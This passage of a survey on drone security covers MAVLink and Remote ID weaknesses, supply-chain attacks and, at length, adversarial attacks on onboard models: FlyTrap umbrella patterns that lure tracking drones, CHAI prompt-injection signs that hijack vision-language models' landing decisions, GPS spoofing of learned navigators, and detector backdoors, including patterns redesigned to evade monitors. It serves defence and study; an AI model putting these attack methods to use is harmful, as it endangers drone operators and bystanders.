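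Neither method checks whether a genuine command is harmful. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes SMACCMPilot, an autopilot from a US military research project that accepted only authenticated, correctly formed commands. A harmful command that the protocol allowed would still have worked. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) describes a failure that involved no attacker. An ArduPilot drone accepted an incomplete mission because waypoints from an earlier failed upload were still in memory, and midway through the flight it began to follow the old plan. An authentication tag on each waypoint would not have prevented this, because every waypoint was genuine. The autopilot needed to check that all the waypoints belonged to the same upload.

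### Official vulnerability notices in 2026

MAVLink signing is off by default, which US authorities listed as a vulnerability in 2026. According to *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), anyone with access to the MAVLink interface can send any message without signing, including commands to the autopilot's operating system. The entry records a severity of 9.3 out of 10. *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry as affected worldwide.

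In Help Net Security's *Aviation cyber risk sits on the ground* (2026), the head of the company that reported the problem said the attack required no clever exploit because the system worked as designed. The PX4 project says it leaves message signing off by default to make development and testing easier, and that whoever builds a drone for real use must secure the link. Some older versions gave builders less choice. In an undated forum post titled *Message Signing In PX4*, a user named John asked whether PX4 would ever support signing and noted that a proposal to add it had been open since 2021.

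PX4 also had an ordinary programming error. Before version 1.17.0-rc2, any device connected through MAVLink could read, change or delete files on the flight controller without authentication, according to *CVE-2026-32709* from CERT.hr, Croatia's national cybersecurity team.

Closed commercial drones have had similar problems. NVD's *CVE-2026-78306* lists 16 DJI models that accept unauthenticated commands over Bluetooth. An attacker in Bluetooth range can change the drone's Wi-Fi settings and cut off its pilot, which could lead to control of the flight, according to the notice. Mondo's *Otkriven ozbiljan propust na DJI dronovima* reports that the researchers did not demonstrate a full takeover and that there was no evidence of real attacks. A firmware update fixes the problem.

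*CVE-2026-1743* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how an attacker could get past authentication on four older DJI models by recording and replaying a Wi-Fi pairing exchange. The attack is difficult, and the notice gives it a low severity score of 2.3 out of 10.

### Remote ID and false aircraft

A drone sends Remote ID over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to anyone nearby. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) lists what the United States requires in each broadcast:

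- a serial number or a temporary session number
- the position and altitude of the drone
- the position and altitude of the control station
- the drone's velocity, the time and any emergency status

A session number hides the serial number but not the operator's position, which can help a thief or an angry neighbour as well as the police.

US rules do not require Remote ID messages to be authenticated, so a transmitter on the ground can announce a drone that does not exist. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who records an honest operator's broadcasts and replays them near a stadium where flying is banned. The police may then investigate the wrong person, and repeated false reports could overwhelm them. A smuggler's drone could also copy a registered drone's identity to look legitimate.

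False broadcasts may also endanger other drones. Many small drones have no sensor that reliably detects nearby aircraft, so a planner could use Remote ID broadcasts to keep them apart. A broadcast for a drone that doesn't exist could make a real one swerve, and a drone that reported the wrong position could come too close unnoticed.

### Proving who sent a broadcast

The standard that many manufacturers follow for Remote ID includes an optional digital signature, but observers need an internet connection to check it. The Drone Remote ID Protocol (DRIP), a set of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), derives a drone's identifier from its public key. A receiver that already has the necessary records can then check the drone's signature offline.

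A typical signature of this kind is 64 bytes long, while a standard Remote ID message is 25 bytes. The signature alone therefore takes at least three messages, and an observer who misses one may be unable to check the signature. DRIP reduces this overhead by letting one signature cover several earlier messages.

TBRD, proposed by Veara and colleagues, delays the release of its keys, as Galileo's OSNMA does, so late replays fail. Before each flight, the pilot's phone generates a chain of keys, registers the chain's starting value with a traffic-management service and loads the keys onto the drone. Each broadcast carries a tag and the key for an earlier tag. An observer can record the messages offline and check them later against the registered value. If the drone runs out of keys mid-flight, it goes back to unauthenticated broadcasts.

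Anonymous schemes also try to protect the operator's identity. ARID (anonymous remote identification) uses short-lived pseudonyms that only a trusted authority can link to the operator. With a group signature, an observer can tell that some registered drone sent the message, but only the group's manager can find out which. Group signatures are generally longer and slower to compute than ordinary ones, which is a serious drawback when even 64 bytes is a lot to send. They also make it harder to exclude a single stolen drone. Hiding the operator's name is of limited use while the broadcast gives the operator's position.

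Authentication also does not guarantee that the reported position is true, because a drone whose satellite receiver is being spoofed will sign the false position. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) compares the claimed position with the strength of the received signal, which fades with distance. A receiver may not know the transmitter's power, so comparing readings from several receivers is more informative than relying on one absolute reading.

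### A false forecast on its way into a route

A route planner also depends on messages about conditions the drone cannot detect from the ground, such as wind along the route, airspace restrictions and other traffic. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025) warn that attackers who alter a drone system's databases can change flight paths or disable no-fly zones.

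Suppose a delivery drone has an airspeed of 15 metres per second and 20 minutes of battery, and must reach a customer 6 kilometres away. An altered forecast shows calm air, so the planner approves the flight based on an estimated round trip of 13 minutes. The actual headwind is 10 metres per second, which cuts the drone's ground speed to 5 metres per second. Although its sensors and autopilot work correctly, the drone takes 20 minutes to reach the customer and arrives with an empty battery.

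A false map or traffic feed also corrupts the drone's flight plan. If an attacker deletes a no-fly zone from the map, the planner may route the drone through it, and the drone's cameras cannot catch the error because a legal boundary is not visible. Fake aircraft in the traffic feed cause detours or cancelled flights. Deleting a real aircraft is more dangerous because the planner may send the drone across its path.

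The first protection is mutual authentication, in which the operator's computer checks that it has reached the real service and the service checks that the request comes from a registered operator. This stops impostors, but attackers who break into a genuine provider can still send false data over a secure connection. The weather office or mapping agency should therefore sign its own data so that the provider can't alter it unnoticed. Each item also needs an issue time and an expiry time. Otherwise, an attacker could resend yesterday's forecast of calm weather with its original, valid signature.

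Comparing weather and airspace data from two providers can expose an error at the source, unless both resell the same data. When the providers disagree, the planner can assume the stronger wind and respect every no-fly zone that either one reports. However, an attacker who controls one feed can then ground the fleet by reporting a false storm.

The aircraft can also check the forecast in flight. After three minutes, the drone in the example should have covered 2.7 kilometres but has covered only 0.9. If the software turns it back then, a tailwind brings it home in 36 seconds. A rule that compares progress with battery use needs no cryptography and works equally well whether the forecast was forged or simply mistaken.

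### Signed firmware and secure start-up

Altered firmware gives an attacker more lasting control than a forged command, because it can disable the checks that would reject later forgeries. Manufacturers can protect firmware by signing it digitally and having the drone check the signature at every start. PX4 offers this check through its bootloader, the small program that runs before the autopilot. The bootloader holds the manufacturer's public key and does not start the autopilot if the firmware has changed or has the wrong signature. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* describes a similar arrangement, in which the builder creates the keys.

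The bootloader also needs protection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends in its *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* storing the bootloader's first stage in memory that nobody can rewrite and having each stage check the next. The guide also recommends blocking older firmware, because an old release still has a valid signature. An attacker could otherwise reinstall a version of PX4 with the file-access error.

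Secure start-up offers little protection if the circuit board has an open debugging port, because someone with physical access to the drone can use the port to replace all the software. If a manufacturer using secure start-up loses its private key, it can't issue updates, and recovering each drone requires special equipment. PX4 recommends the feature only for manufacturers.

### Attacks through suppliers

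Attackers try to reach drones through the companies that supply them. On 24 July 2026, someone took control of the web domain of CubePilot, an Australian maker of flight controllers. The attacker could redirect visitors to other servers and obtained valid security certificates for the company's sites, according to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026). With those certificates, a browser would have shown a normal secure connection. CubePilot told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had checked the files. Because a firmware signature does not depend on the website, it protects against this kind of attack unless the attacker also obtains the signing key.

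Attackers broke into the network of the German drone maker Quantum Systems and placed malicious code on an internal server, disguised as an update to the company's flight-planning software, according to TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones*. The false update reached servers belonging to the German armed forces and other customers, but not the aircraft. RMF24's *Flota niemieckiej armii była uziemiona. Cyberatak na producenta dronów* reports that staff noticed it because nobody had scheduled an update, and cites *Der Spiegel* as saying that the armed forces temporarily grounded the fleet. According to UA.News' *Quantum Systems reports cyberattack in Germany*, Germany's defence ministry did not comment on the grounding, and the company said that users faced no risk.

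Signatures may fail in a case like this, because intruders inside a manufacturer's network might get its systems to sign the malicious update. Keeping the signing key on a separate, offline machine makes that harder. The discovery in Germany depended on a simpler measure, a record of expected updates.

Everyday maintenance also exposes ground stations to malware. Shrestha and colleagues describe how a virus at a US Air Force base recorded drone pilots' keystrokes in 2011. Removable drives had carried it between networks that were supposed to be separate.

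Bought-in parts often run their own firmware, which the autopilot's signature does not cover. *Made in China, flying for Britain*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security consultant, reports that tests on cameras intended for Royal Navy drones found components that sent regular signals to an internet address in China. There is no evidence that they sent images or secret data, and the navy's testers had the cameras' internet access removed. The consultant argues that buyers usually know their direct suppliers but know much less about those companies' own suppliers. Cutting off connections that a component does not need takes less work than tracing every part, and it limits the damage when tracing fails.

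### Keys on a captured drone

Someone who recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy its keys and any machine-learning models on board. PX4 stores the MAVLink signing key in a file on a removable memory card, and anyone holding the card can read it. If the whole fleet uses the same key, losing one drone exposes all the others. PX4 blocks changes to the signing key while a drone is ready to fly or flying, so the rest of the fleet must land before the operator can replace the stolen key. Losing one drone can also expose the fleet's telemetry links, because common telemetry radios encrypt with a single fixed key shared by every radio in the network.

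Giving each drone its own keys confines the damage from stolen keys to one aircraft, and making new keys for each flight limits it further. In TBRD, a thief who extracts the keys can imitate the drone's Remote ID only until the registered flight period ends.

A hardware-bound key is harder to copy because a secure chip creates it and calculates tags or signatures internally, so the key never appears in the drone's ordinary memory. A thief can still use the chip to sign messages for as long as the drone works. OWASP's guide describes a partial remedy called measured boot, which records the software loaded at each stage and can withhold decryption keys if any of it differs from the expected version. The operator should also cancel the lost drone's credentials, since measured boot doesn't stop a thief who leaves the software unchanged.

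### What cryptography costs on board

The figures below suggest that small drones can handle authentication, although some cryptographic methods are too demanding for slow hardware.

| Defence | Time and data | Key management |
|---|---|---|
| MAVLink 2 signing | 13 bytes per message | One shared key, replaced by hand on every device |
| Digital signature on each Remote ID broadcast | 1.2 seconds to compute in Veara and colleagues' comparison | A registered public key for each drone |
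| TBRD | 10 milliseconds, with half the authentication overhead | A new key chain for each flight |
| PX4 secure start-up | 64 bytes and a quick check at start-up | A private key the manufacturer must neither lose nor leak |
| Signed weather and map data | One check per download, usually on the ground | Trusted public keys for each provider |

MAVLink's 13-byte signature takes 0.4 milliseconds to send at 250 kilobits per second and 5.4 milliseconds at 19.2 kilobits per second, the fastest and slowest rates that *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* gives for common telemetry radios. Neither delay matters to a pilot, and the fast loop that keeps the drone level doesn't wait for the radio. But signatures can take up too much of a slow link's capacity. At 50 messages a second, they use about 2% of the faster link and 27% of the slower one, so an operator on the slower link would have to send fewer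 status reports.

The objection is partly valid for Remote ID. The drone broadcasts every second, so a processor that needs 1.2 seconds for a digital signature cannot sign every message. TBRD takes 10 milliseconds, only 1% of the available time. The 1.2-second figure applies to one implementation, and a faster chip or better software would reduce it.

Battery use is a much weaker objection. If the processor draws half a watt while calculating and the drone needs 100 watts to hover, calculating signatures continuously would shorten a 20-minute flight by only about 6 seconds. At TBRD's 1%, the loss would be less than a tenth of a second.

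Managing signing keys takes more time than computing the signatures. PX4 cannot replace keys automatically. At five minutes per drone, replacing the keys on 100 drones would take more than eight hours, and the operator must also update every ground station and companion computer that communicates with them. This makes it tempting to use one key for the whole fleet, despite the risk if a drone is captured.

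## Manipulating the models that see and plan

A drone with accurate sensors, authenticated commands and unaltered software can still fly unsafely if one of its learned models misinterprets the scene. An attacker may be able to cause such an error just by placing a printed object in the camera's view.

### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and theft

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a trained model's input, not the model itself, as with the printed eyeglass frames that defeated face-recognition systems. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data, which cause the trained model to make errors. A backdoor causes errors only when a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small printed patch, appears in the image, so ordinary testing may not reveal it.

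Model theft means copying a model without permission. An attacker without a captured drone to copy the parameters from can still train an imitation by sending the model pictures and collecting its answers. The owner loses a trade secret, but the greater danger to flight is that the thief can use the copy to develop an evasion attack in private. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much having the parameters helps an attacker. With full access to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, they made small changes to an image's pixels and got the plan they wanted in 94% of cases. The same changes almost never worked on GPT-4o, whose parameters they did not have.

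*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) adds membership inference to the usual list of attacks, in which an attacker works out whether a particular image was in the training data. This threatens privacy more than it threatens the drone's flight.

Evasion is much harder outdoors than on a computer. An attacker with a stored image can adjust every pixel, but one who prints an object has no control over the camera, which may see it from 5 metres or 20, from the side, in shade or in glare. The attacker therefore looks for a single pattern that works well on average:

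**choose pattern A to minimise the average, over conditions t, of L(model(t(A)), target)**

Here *t(A)* is the pattern as the camera would see it at one distance, angle and brightness, and *L* measures how far the model's answer is from the one the attacker wants. A computer simulates many such conditions and adjusts the pattern slightly each time.

### What height does to a pattern

Height limits how much of a pattern the camera can resolve. For a camera that points straight down,

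**ground distance per pixel = height × pixel size ÷ focal length**

From a height of 100 metres, a camera with 2.4-micrometre pixels and an 8.8-millimetre lens captures 2.7 centimetres of ground per pixel. A sheet 60 centimetres wide is about 22 pixels across at that height and 220 pixels across from 10 metres. The whole sheet therefore takes up a hundred times fewer pixels from 100 metres than from 10.

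Many models receive even less detail, because the software shrinks the picture first. The last column below assumes the software shrinks the picture from 5,500 pixels wide to 640.

| Height | Ground covered by one pixel | Width of a 60 cm sheet | Width after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.27 cm | 220 pixels | 26 pixels |
| 30 m | 0.82 cm | 73 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 100 m | 2.7 cm | 22 pixels | 3 pixels |

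Three pixels are too few to show a fine pattern. Software can keep more detail by cutting the picture into tiles and examining each at full resolution, which helps it find small objects but also preserves small attack patterns. An attacker can also print a larger pattern. From 100 metres, a 6-metre sheet on a roof looks as large as a 60-centimetre sheet from 10 metres. A zoom lens with ten times the focal length would make the smaller sheet look just as large from 100 metres. Height therefore helps protect a survey drone with a wide lens, but it does little for a drone that follows people at close range.

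### FlyTrap: drawing a tracking drone closer

Many camera drones can follow a person automatically. The user marks the person on the screen, and a learned model called a tracker draws a box around the same person in each later picture. The drone turns to keep the box in the centre and moves forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, describe this as the most widely adopted way of controlling the following distance. It relies on simple camera geometry:

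**size in the picture = focal length × real size ÷ distance**

If the tracker's box around a person shrinks, the control software treats the person as having moved away and flies the drone closer. Suppose a drone is following a person 1.8 metres tall from 12 metres away, and the tracker switches to a 45-centimetre figure printed on an umbrella. The figure is a quarter of the person's height, so the drone closes to 3 metres, where the figure looks as tall as the person did at 12.

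Xie and colleagues printed patterns on umbrellas because an umbrella is easy to carry, has a large surface and can hide the person behind it. A drone that comes close enough may hit the person or come within range of a net or other attacks, such as projected light that creates false obstacles.

With a fixed figure, the drone stops when the figure fills the original box. To draw the drone closer, the team optimised other patterns over a series of shorter and shorter simulated distances. As the drone approaches and its camera picks up more detail, the tracker selects a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella, so the drone keeps moving closer. The optimisation also allowed for imperfect aim and changing light, and it raised the tracker's confidence score, because the control software ignores low-scoring boxes.

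The team first compared the designs on recorded video using four trackers, and scored each design by its average success rate across criteria ranging from strict to lenient. The progressive pattern scored 53.6%, the simple pattern 33.9% and a printed photograph of the person 36.0%. When both the person and the place were new, the progressive pattern scored 34.0% and the photograph 12.6%.

The next tests measured how close the drone came:

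| Drone and pattern | Within 9 m (net) | Within 6 m (projected light) | Within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own drone, progressive pattern, two trackers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Team's own drone, simple pattern, four trackers | 100% | 86–100% | 0% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

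The perfect scores in the first row come from favourable conditions. The team knew the trackers' parameters and used the same person and place as in the training videos. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size, so the test covered the tracker and the geometry but not the aircraft's speed, delays or braking. Starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials began within range of the net. The crash column is more informative, and success there depended on the progressive pattern.

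The team tested the three commercial drones in flight, without access to their tracking models. The Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away, while the other two followed at their default distance of about 2 metres. In one demonstration, the team drew the Mini 4 Pro closer and caught it in a net. Each drone made only ten flights, so the percentages are rough. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%.

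The only umbrella that worked on the commercial drones carried a simple, roughly human-shaped pattern designed for a tracker called MixFormer. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten repeated tests, so the drones were reacting to the pattern and not just to the person being hidden. The progressive patterns depended more on the particular tracker. On trackers they were not designed for, the simple patterns scored 13.1% on average and the progressive ones 4.0%. The design that caused a crash in every hand-carried trial has not been shown to work on a commercial drone.

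The attack works at the distance from which consumer drones typically follow people, up to about 20 metres. The patterns came from videos shot within that distance. They worked well at 20 metres when the team filmed them with a high-resolution phone camera, and some may work at 30 or 40. In simulation, the umbrella still worked when its aim was off by about 10 degrees, but its effect dropped sharply by 30 degrees. Police drones with powerful zoom lenses can follow from much further away. Those lenses might still resolve the pattern, but the person may not notice the drone in time to open the umbrella.

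### CHAI: written signs that change a drone's decision

Vision-language models can read text in a picture, so an attacker can also try to influence them with a written sign. This is a form of prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an outside source as an instruction.

*CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"; Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a commercial model, and InternVL2.5-8B, a smaller model with public parameters, on three tasks. In the landing task, the model chose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one for an emergency landing. In the tracking task, which used the drone system CloudTrack, it decided whether a car seen from the air belonged to a particular police department. In the driving task, which used the system DriveLM, it chose what a car should do next, for instance while pedestrians were crossing.

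The researchers assumed an attacker who could query the model and knew its standing instructions, but not its parameters. A second language model proposed short phrases, and a search program then chose the best combination of phrase and colours. The same sign had to work in many pictures, since an attacker can't know exactly where the drone will be when it photographs the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, design pictures | GPT-4o, new pictures | InternVL, design pictures | InternVL, new pictures | InternVL, new pictures without a sign |
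|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 72.8% | 71.4% | 66.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Aerial tracking | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |
| Driving | 81.8% | 81.9% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% |

The percentages measure how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The paper's introduction cites a higher peak of 95.5% for aerial tracking. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for about 2% of the new driving pictures and none of the others, so the attack caused nearly all of its errors. InternVL was already wrong on a third of the new driving pictures without a sign, and the sign added only 18 percentage points.

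The wording of the sign mattered more than its appearance. In the landing task, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 6.3% of the time when only the colours were optimised and 25.5% when only the words were. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%. A sign designed for one view did better on that view, at 84.4%, but worked on only 48.4% of new pictures.

Signs also seem to work better from a height than abstract patterns do. On a different model, LLaVA, an abstract patch that covered most of a rooftop, or 5.5% of the picture, changed the landing decision only 10% of the time. A patch covering 64% of the picture changed it 40% of the time. A sign only has to be legible, and if a model needs letters 10 pixels tall, 27-centimetre letters would be large enough for the camera in the earlier example at 100 metres. Letters that size would fit easily on a roof.

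Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the view changed as the drone descended. The drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but it went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when a sign declared that roof safe.

The only physical test used a small ground robot. When another vehicle blocked the robot's way, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on that vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. InternVL's rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. These rates measure wrong commands, not collisions, because the researchers calculated them from photographs taken by the robot's camera. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe.

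### Results on newer models

Newer models vary in how they respond to text in images. Chang and colleagues tested seven, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by adding plain text to the corner of a picture. GPT-5 could read the text very well but mostly left it out of its plans. This protected it from misleading instructions, but it also missed useful information, such as a notice that an oven was out of order. A drone that responded the same way might disregard a genuine warning painted on a landing pad. Gemini and Claude used helpful text more often than GPT-5, but they also followed misleading text more often.

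GPT-5 resisted plain text, but it may still be vulnerable to a sign optimised as CHAI's were, because CHAI's results for GPT-4o changed greatly with the choice of words and colours.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models that might run on wearable devices, including Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Qwen3-VL. Vulnerability varied widely between models and tasks, and stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model more robust. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), typed instructions were about five times as effective as instructions written in images against GPT-4o, about twice as effective against Claude, and about equally effective against Qwen3-VL. An operator therefore can't judge a model's resistance to signs from its age or general ability, and needs to test the exact version on the drone's own task.

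### False positions in a learned navigator

Some experimental drones use a learned model to choose their path as well as to recognise objects. Reinforcement learning trains this model by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding it for reaching the target and penalising collisions. The model usually takes in a depth image, which shows how far away each part of the scene is, along with the distance and direction to the target. It then outputs a speed and a turn.

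The distance and direction to the target depend on the drone's estimated position, so spoofing satellite navigation changes the model's input without altering the depth image. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) argue in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* that this input has a large effect. The network condenses the depth image into a set of features before adding the position data. It also needs the distance to tell whether the target is in front of an obstacle or behind it. A false distance could therefore make the drone fly forward when it should turn away, even though the obstacle is clearly visible in the depth image.

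Jung and colleagues first let the attacker supply any false position, and the simulated drone turned off its route and hit an obstacle. This attacker had to know the navigation model's parameters and what the drone's camera could see, and the autopilot did not check the innovation, which is the difference between the measured and predicted positions. They then found that a false position could drift at up to about 1 metre per second, or 20 metres in 20 seconds, without failing PX4's check. With the drift limited to that rate, they placed an obstacle 100 metres from the drone and the target 150 metres from it. The drone still hit the obstacle, both when the target was directly behind the obstacle and when it was 30 metres to the side.

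The paper shows flight paths but gives no success rates, so it is evidence that the attack is possible, not that it is reliable. The team also measured the permitted drift in one simulator and applied it as a limit in another, without connecting the autopilot to the navigation model. In the limited version, the attacker still needed to know the drone's true position, a requirement that was also a major obstacle to steering by spoofing at White Sands.

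### Poisoned training data and backdoors

An object detector identifies both what is in a picture and where it is, so a backdoor can affect either. *ODPure* (2026) describes backdoors that make the detector mislabel an object, miss it or detect one that isn't there. For a drone looking for a place to land, missing a person would be the most dangerous of these errors.

Estimates of how much data an attacker must alter vary widely. Liezenga and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained detectors on 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels to "military truck", so that the detectors would later mistake other vehicles with the patch for military trucks. The attack succeeded at most 52% of the time when 40% of the images were poisoned, and at most 10% of the time when 20% were.

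Poisoning 40% of the data would also be hard to hide. In the most successful attack, the detector's F1 score on clean images, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, fell from 94 to 72 out of 100. In many cases, the detectors labelled clean images as trucks about as often as poisoned ones, which suggests that much of the effect came from the false labels rather than the patch.

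*CIS-BA* (2025) reports a far lower threshold. Its trigger is a spatial relationship between two objects, and the attack remains effective when the attacker poisons more than 0.9% of the data. In a set of 10,000 images, that is about 90, few enough to escape a casual inspection. *BadDet+* (2026) describes the practical effect of earlier attacks as limited. It reports that they still failed in some cases after the share of poisoned data was increased substantially. The type of trigger and the training method seem to matter more than the share alone.

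It is unclear how these results apply to aerial images. Liezenga and colleagues used a patch 25 pixels wide in images 320 pixels wide. For the camera in the earlier example, a picture taken from 100 metres covers ground about 150 metres wide. If the software shrank that picture to 320 pixels wide, a patch of the same relative size would have to be nearly 12 metres across. Tiling the picture or flying lower would reduce the size needed. If an operator installs the same detector on a fleet of 100 drones, a backdoor in it would be present on all of them, but would activate only on drones whose cameras capture the trigger.

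A developer can check the data for poisoned images before training. The AutoDetect filter, by Liezenga and colleagues, uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary photographs. The network reconstructs unfamiliar patches badly, so a large error in one small area suggests that someone has altered the image. For the vehicle images, the filter had a 94.1% chance of giving a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one.

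That is a good score, but poisoned images may be rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 10,000 images, 1% of them poisoned, it would flag 90 poisoned images and 990 clean ones. Discarding all 1,080 would do little harm if the data are plentiful, though 10 poisoned images would remain. The filter also looks for patches, so it would probably miss a trigger like CIS-BA's, which is a particular arrangement of ordinary objects.

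### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered examples, with the correct answers, to the training data, so that the model learns to minimise the largest error an attacker can cause within set limits. It is a common defence for image classifiers, but Xie and colleagues know of no version designed for trackers, and Burbano and colleagues leave its effect on vision-language models to future work. Its benefit against either FlyTrap or CHAI has therefore not been measured.

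Blurring, compressing or otherwise cleaning up the picture is unlikely to be an adequate substitute. An attacker can simulate those changes when designing the pattern, and Xie and colleagues consider such methods ineffective against attacks optimised in this way.

### Checking for consistency over time

A real person's shape and movement change smoothly from one video frame to the next, so software can look for tracking results that don't. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks against FlyTrap, then redesigned its pattern to evade them.

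PercepGuard checks the last ten boxes and raises an alarm if they don't change the way a pedestrian's would. It did so in 0.7% of cases during normal tracking and 60.7% during the original attack. After the team redesigned the pattern so that the box kept a person's proportions, the detection rate fell to 2.8%.

VOGUES compares the tracker's result with those of an object detector and a model that estimates the person's pose. Its detection rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4% after the redesign. A plain umbrella also triggered the alarm 66.3% of the time, so an operator would have little reason to trust the alarm in the rain.

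VisionGuard looks for attacks by monitoring the drone's motion for unexpected changes. In a small simulation, it missed the FlyTrap attack at every setting tested, including settings that raised false alarms during normal tracking. FlyTrap draws the drone in smoothly, so the drone moves much as it would when following a person who is walking away.

Attack patterns redesigned to evade PercepGuard and VOGUES lost at most about 10 percentage points of effectiveness against three of the four trackers and became more effective against the fourth. The redesign assumed that the attacker knew both the tracker and the defence, so these checks may still catch a less informed attacker. But their original detection rates greatly overstate how well they work against a determined attacker.

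### Separating instructions from scene text

A drone that ignored all text would be safe from signs like CHAI's, but it would also miss closed-road notices and hazard warnings. Burbano and colleagues point out that requiring proof of who wrote an instruction also works poorly in open places, because a drone in a disaster zone may need to respond to a stranger's warning.

Chang and colleagues instead divided the work between three models. An observer extracts any instructions from the scene, a judge decides whether to follow those instructions or the user's, and a planner acts on the decision. The table shows how often each system followed misleading and helpful text.

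| Model | No defence: misleading / helpful | Observer only: misleading / helpful | Observer and judge: misleading / helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% / 65.0% | 2.4% / 70.7% | 0.7% / 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% / 3.7% | 3.5% / 21.3% | 0.0% / 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% / 45.3% | 36.0% / 52.0% | 0.7% / 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% / 9.3% | 29.1% / 28.3% | 3.3% / 98.0% |

The observer alone made Gemini and Claude much more vulnerable because it drew attention to the text without assessing it. Adding the judge reduced misleading results to 3.3% or less and made all four models far more responsive to helpful text. The combination worked less well with DeepSeek-VL, a smaller open model, which followed helpful text only 38% of the time.

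These percentages appear to come from image-editing tasks, where a wrong decision spoils a picture. Chang and colleagues report that the defence also transferred to a physical system. Running three models in turn on a drone would take longer than running one, and the delay would matter more during an emergency landing than on a slow inspection flight.

A simpler approach alters the text before the model sees it. *QuISE* (2026) compared ten changes on 600 pairs of attacked images and questions. Changes to the meaning, such as deleting the text or substituting a neutral word, protected better than changes to its appearance, such as blurring or rotating it. This fits CHAI's finding that wording matters more than colour. But software that deletes text from a scene must identify which text is malicious, or it will delete genuine warnings too. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on attacks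 against household robots, notes in its overview of existing defences that two others reduce errors caused by misleading text but do not eliminate them.

### Limiting what a model may command

Designers can also limit what a drone does when its model is wrong. Burbano and colleagues illustrate their paper with a police drone that reads a sign and reboots in mid-air. If the software gives the model no reboot command, no sign can make the model reboot the drone, even if the attack goes undetected.

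For a drone that follows people, the obvious limit is a minimum distance measured by a separate range sensor. A printed umbrella can shrink the box the tracker draws around its target, but it should not change the time a laser pulse takes to return. A 3-metre limit would prevent the crashes in the FlyTrap tests but would still let the drone come within range of a net. Xie and colleagues suspect that the DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 crashed partly because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker's state. The Mini 4 Pro never crashed in ten attacks, but it also started six times as far away, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the checks prevent crashes.

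The same approach could help a learned navigator. A separate program that uses only the depth image could stop the drone in front of an obstacle regardless of the navigator's commands, and a false satellite position would not affect it. It could also act as a trusted backup controller. However, it would also stop for false obstacles, such as those created by projected light.

Limits are less effective when the drone must be able to take the harmful action. In CHAI's landing task, both rooftops were permitted, and the model's purpose was to choose between them. A separate detector could reject any roof with people on it, so an attacker would have to mislead two models with the same scene. The detector would not catch hazards it was never trained to recognise, such as loose debris or a roof too weak to hold the drone.

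## What is different about attacking a drone

In CHAI's landing task, the drone had to choose one of two rooftops because it could not stay in the air indefinitely. Ground-based systems are rarely forced to choose, because a data-centre model can withhold its answer and a driverless car can usually stop. The table compares the three, using a small multicopter as the drone.

| Question | Data-centre model | Driverless car | Small drone |
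|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the input? | Anyone who can send it a query or plant text that it will read | Someone on the road, beside it or in a following car | Someone in the camera's view or in radio range |
| What is a safe stop? | No answer | Braking to rest | A controlled landing in a clear place |
| How long is there to react? | Often as long as the operator likes | From under a second to about half a minute in the attacks below | About a second for a false rotation, longer for a false position |
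| What may a defence use? | As much computing as the owner will pay for | Hundreds of watts | A few watts and very little weight |
| How far does it depend on satellites? | Not for position | They are one source of position among several | They are often the only source of absolute position |
| Can someone capture it? | Only by breaking in or stealing files | Yes, but it is hard to carry off or hide | Yes, with a net or after a forced landing |
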